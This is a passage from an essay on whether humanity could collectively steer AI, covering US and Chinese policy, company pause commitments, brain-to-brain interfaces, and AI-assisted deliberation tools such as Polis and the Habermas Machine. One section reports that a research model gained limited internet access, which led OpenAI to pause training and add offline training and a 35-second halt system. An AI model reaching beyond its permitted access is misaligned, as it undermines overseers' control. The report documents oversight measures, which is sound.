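The record of governments and companies steering AI is weaker evidence that humanity as a whole could steer it. The governments best placed to oversee these companies are those of the United States, China, the Netherlands and Taiwan, and they answer at most to their own citizens.

### American and Chinese measures

The United States has the most AI to oversee and has changed its policy most sharply. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy of minimal regulation.

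California had by then passed SB 53, one of the most important of those laws. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If the state catches half of all violations, by the arithmetic of the two-state game SB 53 deters only those worth less than $500,000 to the developer, which is far less than the cost of training a leading model. The EU can fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion.

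The US government has been much more active in restricting what other countries can buy. It has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of its stronger chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 per cent share of the revenue. The government clearly has some control, since it could impose the restriction and then relax it, but neither decision required the agreement of anyone outside the United States.

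China has regulated AI at home for longer than most countries. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion. On 16 October 2026 the government also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

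China's commerce ministry says that one aim is to prevent misuse, and a licensing system could help with that. It could also help China keep an advantage over its rivals, as American chip controls are meant to do for the United States. The two governments have built some of what joint control would need, including lists of sensitive technologies and officials who track where they go, but so far they have mostly used these against each other.

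### Companies that pause and companies that won't promise to

OpenAI has shown that a leading developer can pause its own training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now runs its most advanced training without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Axios had reported an earlier two-week pause of some training in August.

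This was a complete control loop, and the company also changed its system to make a repeat less likely. But OpenAI decided on its own when to stop and restart, and no rival had to stop with it. Pausing for eleven days also required little sacrifice. The pause is good evidence that a company can halt training when it wants to, but it provides little evidence about whether one would hold back for a year while competitors caught up.

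Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to pause if its models became dangerous before it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The main charge is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The organisers also cited the February decision. Within a week they counted more than 1,000 signatures, from signatories ranging from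 safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

Anthropic's reasoning is sound for a single company, and it matches the two-state game, in which holding back alone never benefits a state. But every other developer can reason the same way, and if they all do, nobody ever stops. A company could instead promise to pause if its main rivals did, and support a law requiring them to. It would lose little by making this promise if the others refused, so asking for the promise would be a fairer test of its intentions than demanding that it stop alone.

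Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and some of these include a point at which development must stop. OpenAI's, for example, has a "critical" level at which the company would halt development until it had strong enough safeguards. But the companies write the thresholds, judge whether a model has reached them and can rewrite them. Earlier voluntary commitments were not very reliable either, and a study found that companies had kept some much better than others.

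*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists, held over three rounds in late 2025. The specialists held developers and governments most responsible for dealing with AI's risks, but judged users and the general public most vulnerable. Competition between developers or states was among the five risks they considered most severe, and on average they put the chance of it causing a catastrophe within five years at 16.6 per cent.

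If governments and companies carried on as before, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of becoming catastrophic. With practical safety measures in place, they gave only five a chance of more than 10 per cent, so they evidently believe that steering AI would help a good deal. This comparison is more useful than the individual figures, which are less alarming than they first appear because "catastrophe" here covers anything from a million deaths to a financial loss of $100 billion.

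### What the public wants

Most Americans would accept slower progress in exchange for safety. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. A survey the same year by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that 64 per cent wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it was proven safe and controllable or never developed. Only 5 per cent wanted it as fast as possible. Some campaigners want a global ban.

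Opinion elsewhere is more mixed. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but only 16 per cent of South Koreans were. In the median country, 34 per cent were mainly concerned, 16 per cent were mainly excited, and many people felt both equally. These answers suggest that few people anywhere are asking for the present pace, though they don't show a worldwide demand to slow down.

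Public feeling has sometimes changed policy. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states for ten years from regulating AI, after objections from child-safety groups and from governors and state lawmakers of both parties. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real women and children. After the scandal, EU negotiators agreed in May to ban AI systems that create such images, and the ban took effect on 2 December.

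That ban was part of the same law that postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months. Lawmakers moved quickly against a harm that everyone could see and hardly anyone would defend. They have nothing so definite to forbid when people want slower progress in general, and those people also use the products. Trump issued his order against state AI laws five months after the Senate vote.

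## Linking brains to think together

People who broadly agree about AI can still fail to reach a decision, and making each of them smarter wouldn't necessarily help. Collaborative cognitive enhancement is meant to improve how people think and decide together, and its most ambitious form would connect their brains.

### Four ways to connect minds

*Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) sorts these technologies into four types using two scales, directness and directionality. Directness is how much a tool acts on the brain itself rather than through the senses. A text message is indirect, while a magnetic pulse that makes someone see a flash of light is direct. Directionality describes where the information goes. At the low end, one person sends and another receives. At the high end, many people send and receive at once.

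| | Few directions | Many directions |
|---|---|---|
| **Indirect** | DigiMinds, such as messaging apps | NetMinds, such as software that combines the judgements of thousands of people in real time |
| **Direct** | UniMinds, which include most brain-to-brain interfaces so far | MacroMinds, in which many brains and a computer all exchange signals |

Messaging apps don't fit neatly into their category, since a group chat sends information in every direction. The direct types are easier to tell apart, and each has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, people collaborate but remain separate, while the strong form creates a new joint entity. Every brain-to-brain interface so far is weak, and MacroMinds are hypothetical.

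Linked brains might act together without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers pooled brain signals from three monkeys to steer a marker to a target. Each monkey controlled only two of the three dimensions, so none could reach the target alone. They solved the problem jointly, but they were not a group agent in Pettit's sense, because none knew that the others existed.

### How BrainNet worked

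Rao, Stocco and colleagues (2014), in *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans*, described the first such link between people, which they had demonstrated in August 2013 with one sender and one receiver. Several of the same researchers later connected three people. Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019), in *BrainNet*, had them play a simplified version of Tetris from separate rooms:

1. Two senders see a falling block and the gap it has to fill. The receiver sees the block but not the gap.
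2. Each sender decides whether the block needs turning and looks at one of two lights, which flashes 17 times a second for yes or 15 times for no. The visual part of the brain responds at the same frequency, so electrodes on the scalp can detect which light the sender is watching. This technique, electroencephalography (EEG), takes ten seconds to read an answer.
3. A computer passes the answers to a magnetic coil at the back of the receiver's head. For a yes, the coil gives a pulse strong enough to make the receiver see a flash. For a no, the pulse is too weak. The two senders' pulses come eight seconds apart, for safety.
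4. The receiver considers both answers and chooses whether to turn the block, also by looking at a flashing light.
5. The senders see the result, and everyone goes through the steps once more, which gives them a chance to fix a mistake.

Five groups of three people played 16 trials each. On average they got 13 of the 16 right (81.25 per cent), compared with 50 per cent for guessing, even though the software made one sender's answers wrong in ten of the trials. Receivers gradually learned to rely on the other sender.

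The senders conveyed very little information, less than they could have by speaking. Each of the two senders transmitted one bit, a yes or no, in each of two rounds, so a whole trial carried at most four bits. Even less reached the receiver. The reliable sender's answer and the receiver's decision shared 0.336 bits on average, roughly what two people share if their yes-or-no answers match 83 per cent of the time. For the unreliable sender, the figure was 0.051 bits.

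### Pooling judgements

A collaborative brain-computer interface reads several people's brains and combines the results in a computer, without putting anything into anyone's head. Early versions tried to work out people's decisions from EEG alone and did so poorly. Poli, Valeriani and Cinel (2014), in *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making*, point out that one early version needed seven people to match the accuracy of a single person pressing a button. So they let everyone press a button and used the brain signals only to estimate how likely each answer was to be right.

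Valeriani, Cinel and Poli (2017), in *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface*, tested this approach with pictures of penguins. Each picture appeared for a quarter of a second, and people had to say whether there was also a polar bear. From each person's EEG and response time, the system calculated a weight *w* for that answer, since slow answers are more often wrong. With *d* equal to +1 for yes and −1 for no, the group's decision is

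group decision = sign of Σ *w* × *d*

Suppose one person says yes with a weight of 0.9, and two say no with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The sum is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.1, so the group's answer is yes, although it would have been no under a simple majority vote.

The method helps pairs most. If two people are each right with probability *p* and toss a coin when they disagree, the pair is right with probability *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*, the same as one person alone. The method settles disagreements with weights instead of a coin toss. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* (Cinel, Valeriani and Poli, 2019) reports that this cut pairs' error rates by up to a third across several visual tasks. But in one of the penguin experiments, groups of five, seven or nine did no better with the weights than with a simple majority vote. The researchers also put these groups together afterwards,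 from ten people who had worked alone.

Weighting people's answers by their self-reported confidence worked almost as well as using the brain-based weights, which did better at four of eight group sizes and worse at two. The brain-based weights had a clearer advantage when people could influence each other. In a further experiment, seven pairs saw each other's answers and confidence after every picture. Their own first answers were wrong 33.7 per cent of the time, compared with 22.6 per cent for people working alone. Their stated confidence no longer reliably indicated who was right, but the brain-based estimate still did. The sample was small, and Valeriani and colleagues could only guess why communication did so much harm.

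*Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making* (Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues, 2021) describes later tests that used video. Participants played a soldier in a dark corridor or at an outpost and decided whether an approaching figure wore a helmet or a cap. Groups with the interface were faster and more accurate than groups that used a simple majority vote. Weighting votes by response time alone also beat the majority vote, though it was slightly less accurate than the interface, so part of the benefit can be had by timing mouse clicks, without brain recordings.

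These gains would be hard to extend to governing a technology. The system has to be trained to recognize the brain activity that accompanies each person's correct answers, and in the penguin study researchers trained it on 288 pictures whose answers they already knew. There is no comparable set of past decisions about superhuman AI with known correct answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that such interfaces have mostly handled quick choices between two options, and say they are extending the work to problems that may have no correct answer. Weighting by confidence also assumes that people who are wrong tend to be unsure, which fails when misleading evidence has convinced nearly everyone, as in the earlier jury example.

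### Brain implants in 2026

Implants have made far more progress than scalp electrodes. Casey Harrell, a climate campaigner who has the paralysing disease ALS, communicates at about 56 words a minute through electrodes that record his attempts to speak. *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) reports that he produced more than 1.9 million words in nearly two years. Another system averaged 78 words a minute. According to Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant*, surgeons in Michigan gave a 68-year-old woman the first implant in a trial by the company Paradromics in June 2026. The company plans to enrol ten people. The implant has over 400 electrodes, needs no cable through the skin and can pick up words she only imagines saying, according to News India Times' *She lost her voice*.

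Typing has improved too. The Brighter Side of News' *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type* describes how T18, a person with a spinal cord injury, typed 110 characters a minute by attempting finger movements, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. The keyboard had 30 characters, so each character carried at most log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits.

For comparison, Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech carries about 39 bits per second on average across 17 languages. The figures for speech implants below are based on the assumptions that ordinary speech runs at about 150 words a minute and that each word carries the same information whether it is spoken aloud or produced through an implant.

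| Channel | Speed | Bits per second, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| BrainNet, two senders to one receiver | 2 bits in 18 seconds | 0.1 |
| Typing implant | 110 characters a minute | Up to 9 |
| Speech implants | 56 to 78 words a minute | 15 to 20 |
| Ordinary speech | 150 words a minute | 39 |

The best implants have reached about half the speed of talking, which is a great help to people who can't talk but not yet useful to others. These implants only read from the brain, and the words reach other people through a loudspeaker or a screen. A brain-to-brain interface must also write to the brain. Writing complex information into a healthy brain is much harder than reading from it, and BrainNet's flashes carry far less information than a sentence. A review by Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, still lists limited bandwidth and delays among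 the main obstacles to closer links between bodies and machines.

### Bandwidth or conflicting interests?

Even if engineers solved all of this, linking everyone to everyone else would take *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links for *n* people, which is 3 links for three people, 4,950 for a hundred and about 32 billion billion for eight billion. Nobody could attend to that many links either. At BrainNet's pace of one flash every eight seconds, receiving a single yes or no from everybody else on Earth would take one person about 2,000 years.

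A practical network would therefore connect each person to a central computer, which would need only eight billion links. The computer would have to summarise what everyone thought, so much would depend on who designed the summary.

More bandwidth probably wouldn't solve the main problem. A complete ranking of three policies, such as a ban, licensing and free use, is one of six possible orders and fits into three bits. A BrainNet sender could transmit it in half a minute, and a paper ballot can already convey it. If people's rankings produce a cycle, in which each policy loses to another by majority vote, sending the rankings faster doesn't remove it. Similarly, in the prisoner's dilemma between two states, each side already knows what the other wants, and each still does better by building, whatever the other does.

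Better communication could help where the obstacle is mistrust, as in the version of the game where building risks catastrophe for both states. A brain link that reliably revealed a leader's intentions might reassure the other side. But the leader could later change her mind or lose office, and she might not know about a secret laboratory in her own country. Inspecting data centres would be more useful than linking leaders' brains.

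### The case for a hivemind

A deeper connection might change what people want, as well as what they know about each other. *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (Danaher and Petersen, 2020) argues that people should take this possibility seriously. It defines a hivemind broadly as any group of agents that together form a further agent of some moral significance, so couples and companies may already qualify. In the narrow sense, the members merge into the whole and no longer matter morally as individuals. The two senses differ by degree in how far the members share beliefs, goals and reasoning, and in how far they share experiences.

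Their opening argument is that moral views have changed enormously. A typical European man of the late 1700s would probably have endorsed slavery, so people today should allow that their own commitment to individualism could be mistaken. This earns the idea a hearing and no more, as they accept. They then give four reasons to want a hivemind:

- It could bring a closeness that separate minds never quite reach.
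- It could solve problems that are too big for individuals, as research teams already do.
- It could make people more impartial, because self-interest depends on a sharp line between oneself and others.
- It could give life meaning by making each person part of something larger, which might also outlive them.

The argument about impartiality matters most for collective control. If a single mind replaced two rival governments, it would add up their payoffs. In the original game, the total is 6 if both hold back, 4 if only one builds, and 2 if both build, so the merged mind would hold back.

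That only works if the merger includes everyone who could build the technology. A hivemind of half the world would face the other half exactly as one state faces another now, and the argument doesn't show that it would be kind to outsiders. Danaher and Petersen count any merging of two or more people as a hivemind society, reject forcing anyone to join, and don't promise a merger of all humanity.

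The argument that linking brains would help people solve problems is weaker than it looks. Research teams do well partly because their members are separate people who know different things and catch each other's mistakes. A fully merged humanity might hold more knowledge than any person ever has, but there would be nobody outside it to point out its mistakes.

Some critics think individualism is too deeply rooted to give up. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone with a single body has to settle on a single plan of action, which makes a person the basic kind of agent. Danaher and Petersen answer that this depends on present technology, and Korsgaard allows for that. Other critics point to communist regimes that sacrificed millions of people to the collective. The reply is that those regimes used coercion and wanted equality, not a group mind. That is true, but they still show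 the danger of letting a few people speak for the whole, which a shared mind would not obviously prevent.

### Autonomy, manipulation and responsibility

The hardest objection from autonomy concerns consent. Agreeing to join a hivemind might resemble agreeing to become a slave, which most people think nobody can validly do. Danaher and Petersen reply that a slave still has a sense of self but lacks freedom, whereas someone who dissolves into a hivemind has no self left to suffer. They think voluntary euthanasia is a closer comparison. That comparison may put off more people than it persuades. They also suggest trying moderate forms before any irreversible step.

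BrainNet also demonstrated manipulation on a small scale. The software falsified one sender's answers before they reached the receiver, who saw the same kind of flash whether or not an answer had been falsified. Receivers could learn to discount that sender because they found out after each block whether they had been right. A network that decided only once whether to permit a technology would not give receivers this chance to learn from repeated feedback.

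More direct links could make tampering harder to notice. Lyreskog and colleagues worry that an interface could produce new desires or intentions in a member who couldn't tell whether they were her own. They also expect any large network to need what they call an Organizer, a computer that weighs everyone's contributions and reaches a result. The better the Organizer works and the more people it serves, the harder it becomes to explain any particular decision. The people who ran it could tilt the outcome while every member felt that the group had decided.

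Responsibility would be unclear even if everyone were honest. If two people merge, do something terrible and then separate, they might be responsible as individuals or as a pair, or the culprit might no longer exist. Lyreskog and colleagues tentatively suggest holding members responsible for results they intended or could foresee. That is sensible for two people, but perhaps nobody in a network of a billion could foresee what the network would do, in which case nobody would be held responsible.

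They also propose treating a merged mind as one individual only if its members can't be separated again. Whether members can leave also matters for control. Those who dislike a decision may leave if they can, and the old conflict returns. If no one can leave, the network can hold everyone to its decision, but no one remains outside it to undo a mistake.

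## Group deliberation and forecasting with AI help

Software can help people think together without connecting their brains. Everyone keeps a separate mind and can reject the result, so the worst problems of a hivemind don't arise. The main difficulty is holding a discussion among many people. Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public study an issue and make recommendations, typically have 50 to 200 members (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, 2026). A referendum can include a whole country, but many voters never discuss the question with anyone who disagrees. AI might let far more people take part in a real discussion, because it can read and sort a million comments.

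### How Polis finds agreement

Polis is open-source software for consulting large groups. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) describes how it works. The organiser writes opening statements, usually about 23. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters but can't reply to anyone else's, which makes it hard to start a quarrel.

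The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. The software finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most, uses them as the axes of a map, and groups people who are close together on it. It can then pick out statements popular in every group, which technologists call group-informed consensus, according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025).

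One way to measure this consensus is to multiply together the share of each group that agrees. Suppose one group has 90 people and the other has 10. If 95 per cent of the large group and 10 per cent of the small one agree with a statement, it has 86.5 per cent support overall but scores 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. A statement that 70 per cent of each group accepts has less support overall but scores higher, at 0.49. The measure therefore favours statements that both groups support over those that mainly the larger group supports.

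The results also depend on choices that participants never see. Gelauff studied 119 Polis conversations and found that the software always looks for between two and five groups, so its results can't show the public as a single group. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, it matched the published number in only 70 of 112 cases. Organisers rejected about 45 per cent of the statements participants submitted, though the share was lower in a typical conversation.

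Polis's standard formula for choosing which statement to show next also favours agreement. After ten votes, a statement that every voter liked gets 121 times the weight of an equally divisive one that every voter disliked. Polis is still a good way to find possible compromises, but its map is weaker evidence of how a population divides.

### What happened in Taiwan

Taiwan has made the best-known use of Polis. In 2014 protesters in the Sunflower Movement occupied the parliament over a trade deal with China. The government then asked a community of volunteer programmers to create a way of consulting the public, which became vTaiwan. It was first tested in August 2015, on how to regulate the ride-hailing company Uber, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*. In the instructions on vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客*, the organisers asked people to begin their statements with "I feel"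 and explained that the aim was to find different groups and shared opinions, not to count how many people held each view. They also promised to ask the transport ministry for a response.

vTaiwan held detailed deliberations on 28 issues, and 80 per cent of them led to legislative action, according to Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*. That is a high rate, but Audrey Tang, who helped to build the system and later became digital minister, co-wrote the account that gives it. "Legislative action" also doesn't tell us how closely the laws followed what participants wanted. Most of the issues concerned technology regulation, such as financial technology and the sharing of intimate images without consent. At its peak vTaiwan had about 200,000 users, or roughly 1 per cent of the population.

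According to the Computational Democracy Project, officials had to take part in the vTaiwan process, but Plurality says vTaiwan struggled partly because the government had no duty to respond. vTaiwan also relied heavily on volunteers, and participation fell when the pandemic stopped in-person meetings. Join, a government platform, has lasted better. Officials must answer a proposal on Join if enough people support it, and about half the population has used the site.

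In the Uber case, the consultation helped produce rules that many people could accept, but public consensus alone did not make Uber comply. The government kept fining its drivers, and the company suspended its service in February 2017 before returning two months later with licensed rental-car firms. Humanity as a whole has nothing for AI like the Taiwanese ministry that could enforce these rules.

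### The Habermas Machine, step by step

Polis chooses among statements that people have already written. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, writes new ones. It takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure, which takes about 15 minutes per question:

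1. Each member of a group, usually of five, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model uses the opinions to draft many possible group statements.
3. A second model, trained on the rankings of earlier participants, predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select drafts for the group. The members then rank these themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
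5. Each member privately criticises the winner. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the group ranks a selection of them as before.
6. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting rule compares statements in pairs and can pick a winner even when majority preferences form a cycle, as they did in the example of a ban, licensing and free use. It also prevents several nearly identical statements from splitting the vote. Arrow's theorem still applies to the rule, but the members can reject its choice.

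Tessler and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, they recruited 75 groups of six and trained one person in each group as the mediator, promising a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. That is a fairly small advantage over amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. Speed was the larger practical difference, since the machine took seconds and the human mediators took minutes.

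Participants preferred the revised statement to the original in about two thirds of cases. In a separate test, groups ranked revisions that used their criticisms above revisions made without them, so their preference wasn't due only to the extra effort they had put in.

### Did groups become less divided?

The researchers measured how divided a group was by subtracting the minority's percentage from the majority's, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points after deliberation. This is equivalent to one person moving to the majority side in every five groups, since each such move adds 40 points in a group of five. Most people said their view had not changed, but the share of unanimous groups in the first of three sets of tests rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

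Groups that only read each other's opinions did not become less divided, so the mediation seems to have reduced division in the other groups. The mediator may not need to be an AI, because opinions moved similarly when a human mediator wrote the preferred statement.

In groups that disagreed, an average of 29 per cent of members held the minority view. The first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29 per cent, and the revised statements gave them 36 per cent. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused this, but a minority may lose supporters even when a statement gives its views more weight than its share of the group.

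The team then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The system can evidently help people discover that they agree, but it may do little on issues where they have already taken sides.

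### Criticism and larger groups

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes the Habermas Machine as a tool for people who are already informed. The machine doesn't check facts or teach people about an issue. If everyone in a group has read the same misleading report, it can turn their shared mistake into a clear and popular statement. Real citizens' assemblies hear from experts for this reason, but the online one did not.

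Other critics question whether agreement should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a 2025 argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's account of deliberation, which does not treat consensus as something organisers should steer a discussion towards. This is a fair warning, but a mediator could also write a statement of what a group agrees on and where it still differs. That would be especially useful in talks about AI, where a vague call for "responsible innovation" would win wide support without settling any disagreements.

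The system also protects minorities only on average. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) notes that the system doesn't guarantee a minority any influence in a particular discussion. A country asked to give up a valuable technology would want that guarantee.

Nobody has shown that the method works for very large groups. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out that the experiments used groups of up to five and that larger ones might produce short, bland statements. They suggest starting with small groups. For example, a thousand people could form 100 tables of ten. The system would look for agreement at each table, then combine the tables' statements ten at a time until one remained.

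Ten levels of these ten-person groups would be enough for ten billion people. But if six votes out of ten decided the result at every level, a position could win with the support of only 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent, of the people, provided that they were in the right groups. The Habermas Machine doesn't simply follow the majority, and assigning people to groups at random would make such a result practically impossible, though somebody would have to make sure that the assignment was random.

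AI representatives could save people even more time. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website where AI agents learn their users' views and join discussions on their behalf. Agents working alone gave more uniform opinions than agents that had first interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the agents' opinions partly reflected the tendencies of their underlying models. A discussion among a billion such agents could look much more representative than it was.

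### Swarm software

Swarm software lets people adjust their answers together in real time, somewhat like bees choosing a nest site. In the early version from the company Unanimous AI, each person uses an on-screen magnet to pull a shared puck towards an answer. The software measures how hard and how steadily each person pulls, and the group has to settle on an answer before time runs out.

A newer version divides a large group into small ones that hold conversations at the same time, while AI agents pass ideas between them. In a 2024 study by the company's founder, Louis Rosenberg, and colleagues, people who took an IQ test alone got 45.6 per cent of the questions right, while groups of about 35 using the software got 80.5 per cent.

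Much of that improvement could have come simply from combining many people's answers. Each question on the test has eight possible answers. If everyone had a 46 per cent chance of being right and the mistakes were spread evenly over the other seven answers, the most popular answer in a group of 35 would almost always be correct. A real vote would do worse because questions vary in difficulty, but a vote is still the standard the software has to beat. The test also had correct answers and no conflicting interests, so it is a poor model of a negotiation over AI.

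### AI forecasters

People could also use AI to improve the forecasts they base their decisions on. Researchers learned how to get better forecasts from groups before AI was good at forecasting. Yang and Sandberg explain that forecasting tournaments give more weight to people with good records, put the best of them in teams and teach them to revise their estimates. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, use prices to combine what the bettors know. One market predicted rates of epidemic disease better than past trends did, but gambling laws and a shortage of traders have limited these markets.

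The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70 per cent forecast of an event that occurs scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model on its own test, and projected that AI would catch up around November 2026. In the summer 2026 tournament that Wilson reported, the ten best bots working as a team roughly matched professional forecasters.

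Forecasting bots improve collective judgement. A good human team can answer a few dozen questions a week, while bots can answer thousands and update their answers every hour. A small country could get forecasts that once required an intelligence agency. The benefit is smaller if every government relies on models that make the same mistakes.

Choosing a policy requires more than accurate forecasts. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be very dangerous or fairly safe, and a ban would halve the risk of catastrophe, from 20 to 10 per cent in the first case and from 2 to 1 per cent in the second. Governments have some idea of the danger, so they impose a ban 80 per cent of the time when the technology is very dangerous and 20 per cent of the time when it is fairly safe. The risk is then 8.2 per cent when there is a ban and 5.6 per cent when there isn't. A forecaster who accurately reported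 those two figures would make a ban look harmful, although it halves the risk in both cases. Policymakers need to know what a ban would change, but forecasts of that are harder to score because we can only observe what happens with the ban or without it, never both.

### Assemblies for the whole world

The Global Assembly of 2021, which discussed the climate crisis, is the closest thing so far to a citizens' assembly for humanity. The organisers chose places around the world by a lottery weighted by population, local organisations recruited candidates there, and a second lottery selected 100 members from among them. The members met online with interpreters and presented a declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow, which governments had no obligation to act on. In 2020 John Dryzek and colleagues proposed a similar assembly on genome editing, and such an assembly would be well suited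 to the question of heritable edits.

An assembly of one hundred members is small enough for a good discussion, but each member would represent about 80 million people. If members are drawn by lot purely by population, a country of ten million people has an 88 per cent chance of having no member. A government that disliked the result could easily tell its citizens that foreigners had decided it. A larger assembly would help, and AI translation makes that more practical. But Tessler and colleagues warn in their follow-up that models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in other languages or in non-standard English. Organisers would also need permission, or at least tolerance, from governments that don't allow free discussion.

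### Public input into AI rules

AI companies have tried asking the public how their models should behave. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to consult about 1,000 American adults. They trained a model to follow the statements with the most support across groups, which covered up to 95 ideas. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports an average consensus score of 0.64, so people mostly agreed. The model showed less social bias than a comparison model and was about as capable. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this work to the rules for its Claude models.

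OpenAI funded experiments of its own in 2023, including one with vTaiwan. In 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people in various countries, compared their views with its existing rules and changed some of those rules. These projects are evidence that ordinary people can write usable rules for AI. They are much weaker evidence of public control, because the companies decided which suggestions to adopt. The companies also asked people how a chatbot should behave, but not whether to build a more powerful one.

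### From better deliberation to control

Whoever chooses the question strongly influences the answer. An assembly asked how to make superhuman AI safe will probably give different advice from one asked whether anybody should build it. Participants could set the agenda themselves in an earlier round, as people do when they submit petitions on Join, but someone would still have to decide which petitions are similar enough to combine.

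The operator can also steer a discussion without falsifying any votes. An organiser of a Polis conversation chooses the opening statements and rejects others, and the operator of a system like the Habermas Machine controls how it writes drafts. If a group would accept any of several drafts, the operator can show only the one it prefers. *Agora* (2026) mentions the worry that AI summaries could give a few people too much power to interpret the public's views. Open code and published data would help. It would also help to let people check and correct the system's predictions of their preferences, as Tessler and colleagues suggest. A more demanding safeguard would be to give the same opinions to several independent operators and investigate any differences in their results.

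Participants may cheat too. People in an experiment have little reason to lie about their views on the voting age, but a company with billions of dollars at stake could pay people to join or create false accounts. Yang and Sandberg cite experiments in which a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough to change a group's conventions. Tessler and colleagues admit that nobody knows whether people would still take part in good faith if the result mattered.

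Even an honest and representative process can only help humanity set and revise a goal, and the control loop also requires someone to detect violations and stop them. Better deliberation, like faster links between brains, doesn't change the incentives in the two-state game. It can help more where the obstacle is mistrust, because a joint discussion could reveal that both publics want restraint.

### One institution at a time

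Advocates reply that these tools can be used without waiting for a world assembly. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose building them into governments, companies and international organisations that already have power, and note that some already use them. UN mediators, for example, have used similar software to consult hundreds of people at a time in Libya and Yemen. A regulator could begin with one consultation, and a parliament could require ministers to respond to the results, as Taiwan does with Join.

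This approach avoids the biggest weakness of global assemblies, because the institution can carry out what people recommend. Tessler and colleagues give the example of the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and other members of the public objected to a proposed formula, and the authorities adopted a better one after many rounds of consultation. The process took 20 years, and AI could plausibly have made collecting and comparing opinions faster.

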